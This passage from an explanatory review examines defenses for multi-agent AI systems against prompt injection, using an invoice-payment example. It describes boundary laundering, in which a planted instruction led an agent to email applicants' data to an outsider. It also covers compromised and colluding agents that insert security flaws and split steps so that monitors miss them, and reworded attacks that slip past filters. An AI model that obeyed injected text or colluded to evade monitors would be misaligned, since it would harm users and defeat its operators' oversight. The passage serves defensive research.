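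The policies are meant to close this gap. One of Nikolaou and colleagues' sample rules is

**AG**(call_send_money ⇒ ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted)),

where **AG** means "at every point on every possible path". In words, the agent must never send money if the recipient or the amount comes from untrusted data.

Applied to invoices, the rule would block payments to the criminal's account, but also every honest payment whose amount came from the invoice. The company could instead take the account and amount from its own purchase order and use the invoice only to decide whether to pay. The invoice could still influence that decision, but it couldn't redirect or increase the payment.

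CaMeL checks its policies as the program runs, so it may stop a task that is nearly finished. CaMeLoT adds a check before the program starts. It converts the program into a map of its possible paths, and a standard verification tool searches the map for a path that breaks a rule. If the tool finds such a path, the privileged model gets a description of the problem and can revise the program, perhaps by taking the account number from the company's records. The map allows loops to repeat any number of times, so the tool may reject some safe programs.

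### From one protected agent to several

Running CaMeL in every agent doesn't protect the group. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) shows how an attack can pass from one agent to another. In the invoice example, the orchestrator's program might insert the invoice's description into a message that begins "Pay this invoice". The payment agent treats messages from the orchestrator as requests from its user. Its privileged model therefore reads the instruction hidden in the description as part of a trusted request and may write a program that obeys it.

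The researchers call this boundary laundering and demonstrated it with a database of job applicants. A planted instruction reached the agent that sends notifications, and that agent emailed the applicants' details to an outsider, even though all three agents were running CaMeL.

The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each message into two parts. One part holds the instruction, which the receiving agent's privileged model can read. The other holds data, which that model can refer to by name but never sees. The interpreter refuses any instruction that depends on a tool's output, so the orchestrator would have to send "Pay the invoice in the attached data" and put the invoice's description in the data part.

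Peters-Gill and colleagues tested five models on 949 attacks each. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and none with multi-CaMeL. The table shows the percentage of harmless tasks the agents completed.

| Model | Without CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, on 45 tasks without refusals | 91.1 | 84.4 | 84.4 |
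| GPT-5.5 | 86.6 | 73.2 | 66.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4 | 38.1 | 24.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3 | 42.3 | 26.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8 | 13.4 | 7.2 |

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) credits the original CaMeL with "comparable task performance" on the single-agent version of this test. With several agents, performance fell sharply for the older models and less for the newer ones. GPT-5.5 lost about 21 points with no measured gain in security, since none of the attacks had succeeded against it even without CaMeL. The researchers caution that attacks designed for GPT-5.5 might do better. In a second test, on industrial maintenance, GPT-5.5 lost only eight points.

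Most failures happened because the privileged model had to write its program before seeing any data. If an invoice refers to a credit note, an ordinary agent can look up the note, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if its program already allowed for credit notes.

Multi-CaMeL also has limits. The researchers ran it without policies on data, so their results don't show how well it would protect the account number. The interpreter can miss some indirect influences, such as a value that depends on which branch of the program ran. The method also assumes a hierarchy in which each agent takes instructions from one parent. That fits the company's own agents, but the supplier's agent has no parent in that hierarchy. The company can treat everything the supplier sends as data, which works for an invoice. Abdelnabi and colleagues argue that this works badly for an open negotiation, where an agent has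 to adjust its plans to what the other side proposes.

### The six-agent study

In *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, Paul and Nandy (2026) measured several defenses on one system of six agents that analyze financial filings. Each agent has a role, such as retrieving documents or checking compliance. The researchers wrote 50 versions of each of 14 kinds of attack and tried them on three models from 2024. For each kind, they reported the highest success rate among the models.

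The sanitizing defense combined a format check, a length limit, and a classifier that looks for instructions. In the anomaly detection defense, a separate agent compared the messages with a map of who normally sends what to whom. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

| Defense | Through user input | Through tool outputs | Between agents | Through the orchestrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
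| Warnings in the prompts only | 19 | 43 | 31 | 28 |
| Signing with provenance | 19 | 43 | 2.8 | 18 |
| Sanitizing | 8.4 | 9.5 | 31 | 22 |
| Permissions limited by role | 19 | 34 | 31 | 16 |
| Anomaly detection | 14 | 38 | 24 | 4.5 |
| All four | 3.8 | 4.6 | 1.2 | 3.4 |

Signing cut successful attacks between agents by 91%, and sanitizing cut those through tool outputs by 78%. In their slides for a workshop at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), Paul and Nandy report that anomaly detection achieved "84% detection" of cascading attacks, which spread through the orchestrator. The 84% is the relative drop in the success rate of these attacks, from 28% to 4.5%, not the share that raised an alarm.

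Limiting agents' permissions stopped every observed attempt to use a tool outside an agent's role. But 34% of attacks through tool outputs still succeeded, so preventing this kind of escalation left most of the problem unsolved.

The result for signing is hard to explain. Paul and Nandy write that signatures stop three of the four kinds of attack between agents. The fourth, which floods the receiver with text, succeeded 28% of the time, so the average success rate across all four should still have been about 7% even if the other three never succeeded. One of those three also comes from a compromised agent, whose signature would be valid. Perhaps the provenance records helped, but the paper doesn't separate their effect from that of the signatures. The 91% is therefore weak evidence for signing in general.

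The paper also reports an overall attack success rate of 4.2% with all four defenses, while its figures for the separate categories average 3.2%. Either would be a large drop from the original 31%, at least against fixed attacks not adapted to the defenses.

Paul and Nandy report a delay of 4.7% and a false positive rate of 2.3% for the sanitizer's classifier, but not how many tasks the agents completed. Their typical workflow has 15 messages between agents. If the classifier checks each message and its errors are independent, about 29% of harmless workflows would contain at least one false alarm.

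### When an agent inside the system is the attacker

Signatures, formats and data tracking mostly guard against outsiders. A compromised agent already has a key, knows the format and holds real permissions. *ORBIT* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) tested four defenses against such agents and against users who request harmful actions. In the main test, several agents fixed software problems in a shared codebase while one agent, or two working together, tried to insert security flaws.

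| Defense | Harmful requests, in a browser | One compromised agent, coding | Two colluding agents, coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 72% | 30% |
| Warnings in the prompts | 7% | 64% | 40% |
| Monitor that judges each action | 10% | 12% | 30% |
| Guardian that also sees past actions | 9% | 12% | 34% |
| Separate privileged and quarantined models | 9% | 48% | 24% |

The figures are attack success rates. They aren't comparable across columns, because the researchers tested each attack on the model most vulnerable to it. The differences in the last column are too small to distinguish from chance, so no defense measurably reduced collusion.

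The monitor did well against a single compromised agent because inserting a flaw looks suspicious on its own. But colluding agents can divide the work so that each step looks harmless. In the invoice example, one hijacked agent could create a false purchase order and another could approve an invoice that matches it. Both would be doing their normal jobs, with valid signatures and permissions.

Separating the two models was the only defense that detectably lowered the share of problems solved in the coding test, by 9.2 points. The quarantined model's summaries of tool outputs left out details that the agents needed. The monitor wrongly blocked at least one action in 28% of harmless tasks, but the agents tried again and finished about as many tasks as before. Raising the monitor's threshold removed these false alarms but let the compromised agent succeed 30% of the time instead of 12%. All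 the attacks followed fixed templates, so a more resourceful attacker might do better against any of the defenses.

### Checks at each handoff and in the network

An operator also has to decide where to put the checks. *ChannelGuard* (Hossain, Nipu and colleagues, 2026) puts them at six points where text moves between the user, the agents, their tools and their memory. Each check uses embeddings to compare every sentence with 20 known attack phrases. It blocks text that is too similar to any of them and shortens borderline text to its first two sentences.

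ChannelGuard blocked all 30 attacks hidden in tool outputs on each of five models, but the gain was small because only two of those 150 attacks succeeded without it. It made a bigger difference to attacks in the user's own message, cutting their success rate from 80% to 3% on one small open model and from 77% to 10% on another. Accuracy on 30 mathematics problems didn't change.

Reworded attacks still succeeded against ChannelGuard 57% to 67% of the time, about as often as with no defense. ChannelGuard checks messages in the right places but judges them by their wording. It might catch an invoice with instructions to ignore the agent's rules, but it would probably miss a polite note about new bank details.

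The study also found that a low attack success rate can depend on protection the operator doesn't control. With GPT-5 on Microsoft's Azure cloud service, no attack through tools or memory succeeded, but Azure's filter stopped 54 of the 90 attacks whose outcomes the researchers traced. An operator that moved to another provider could lose that protection without noticing.

*Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (Tran, Dhesi and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting the checks in the network. Every agent gets a companion program, called a sidecar, that all its messages and tool calls must pass through. The sidecar can allow a message, remove parts of it, block it or ask the user. Its rules come from a central system that the agents can't reach, so a hijacked agent can't switch them off. By default, an agent can't contact anyone without explicit permission.

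In the example, a fixed rule would stop the payment history from leaving because the outside address isn't on the list of approved recipients. The changed account number is harder to stop because it travels between two agents that are supposed to talk to each other. For cases that depend on context, Tran and colleagues add a second engine that considers the message's purpose. If a language model makes that judgment, an attacker may be able to fool it too. The proposal is a reference design, and the researchers haven't measured its security or effect on completed tasks.

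### Messages that a checker can't parse

If the supplier's agent sent a latent message, made of internal numerical states, the company would have no fields to validate. Hagag and colleagues exclude continuous and learned forms of communication from ORBIT's scope, so its results don't cover them.

Some of the other mechanisms would still work on latent messages. An agent can sign a block of numbers as easily as a page of text, and a gateway can refuse a payment regardless of why the agent requested it. An interpreter could also label the whole block as untrusted, but a system like CaMeL would then have to keep it away from the privileged model. That conflicts with the usual purpose of a latent message, which is to be fed directly into the model that acts.

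An operator could let a quarantined model read the latent message and pass on only an amount and an order number. That would restore the format check but lose much of the speed and detail that latent messages offer. Otherwise, the safest receivers are agents that cannot send money, release data or delete anything.
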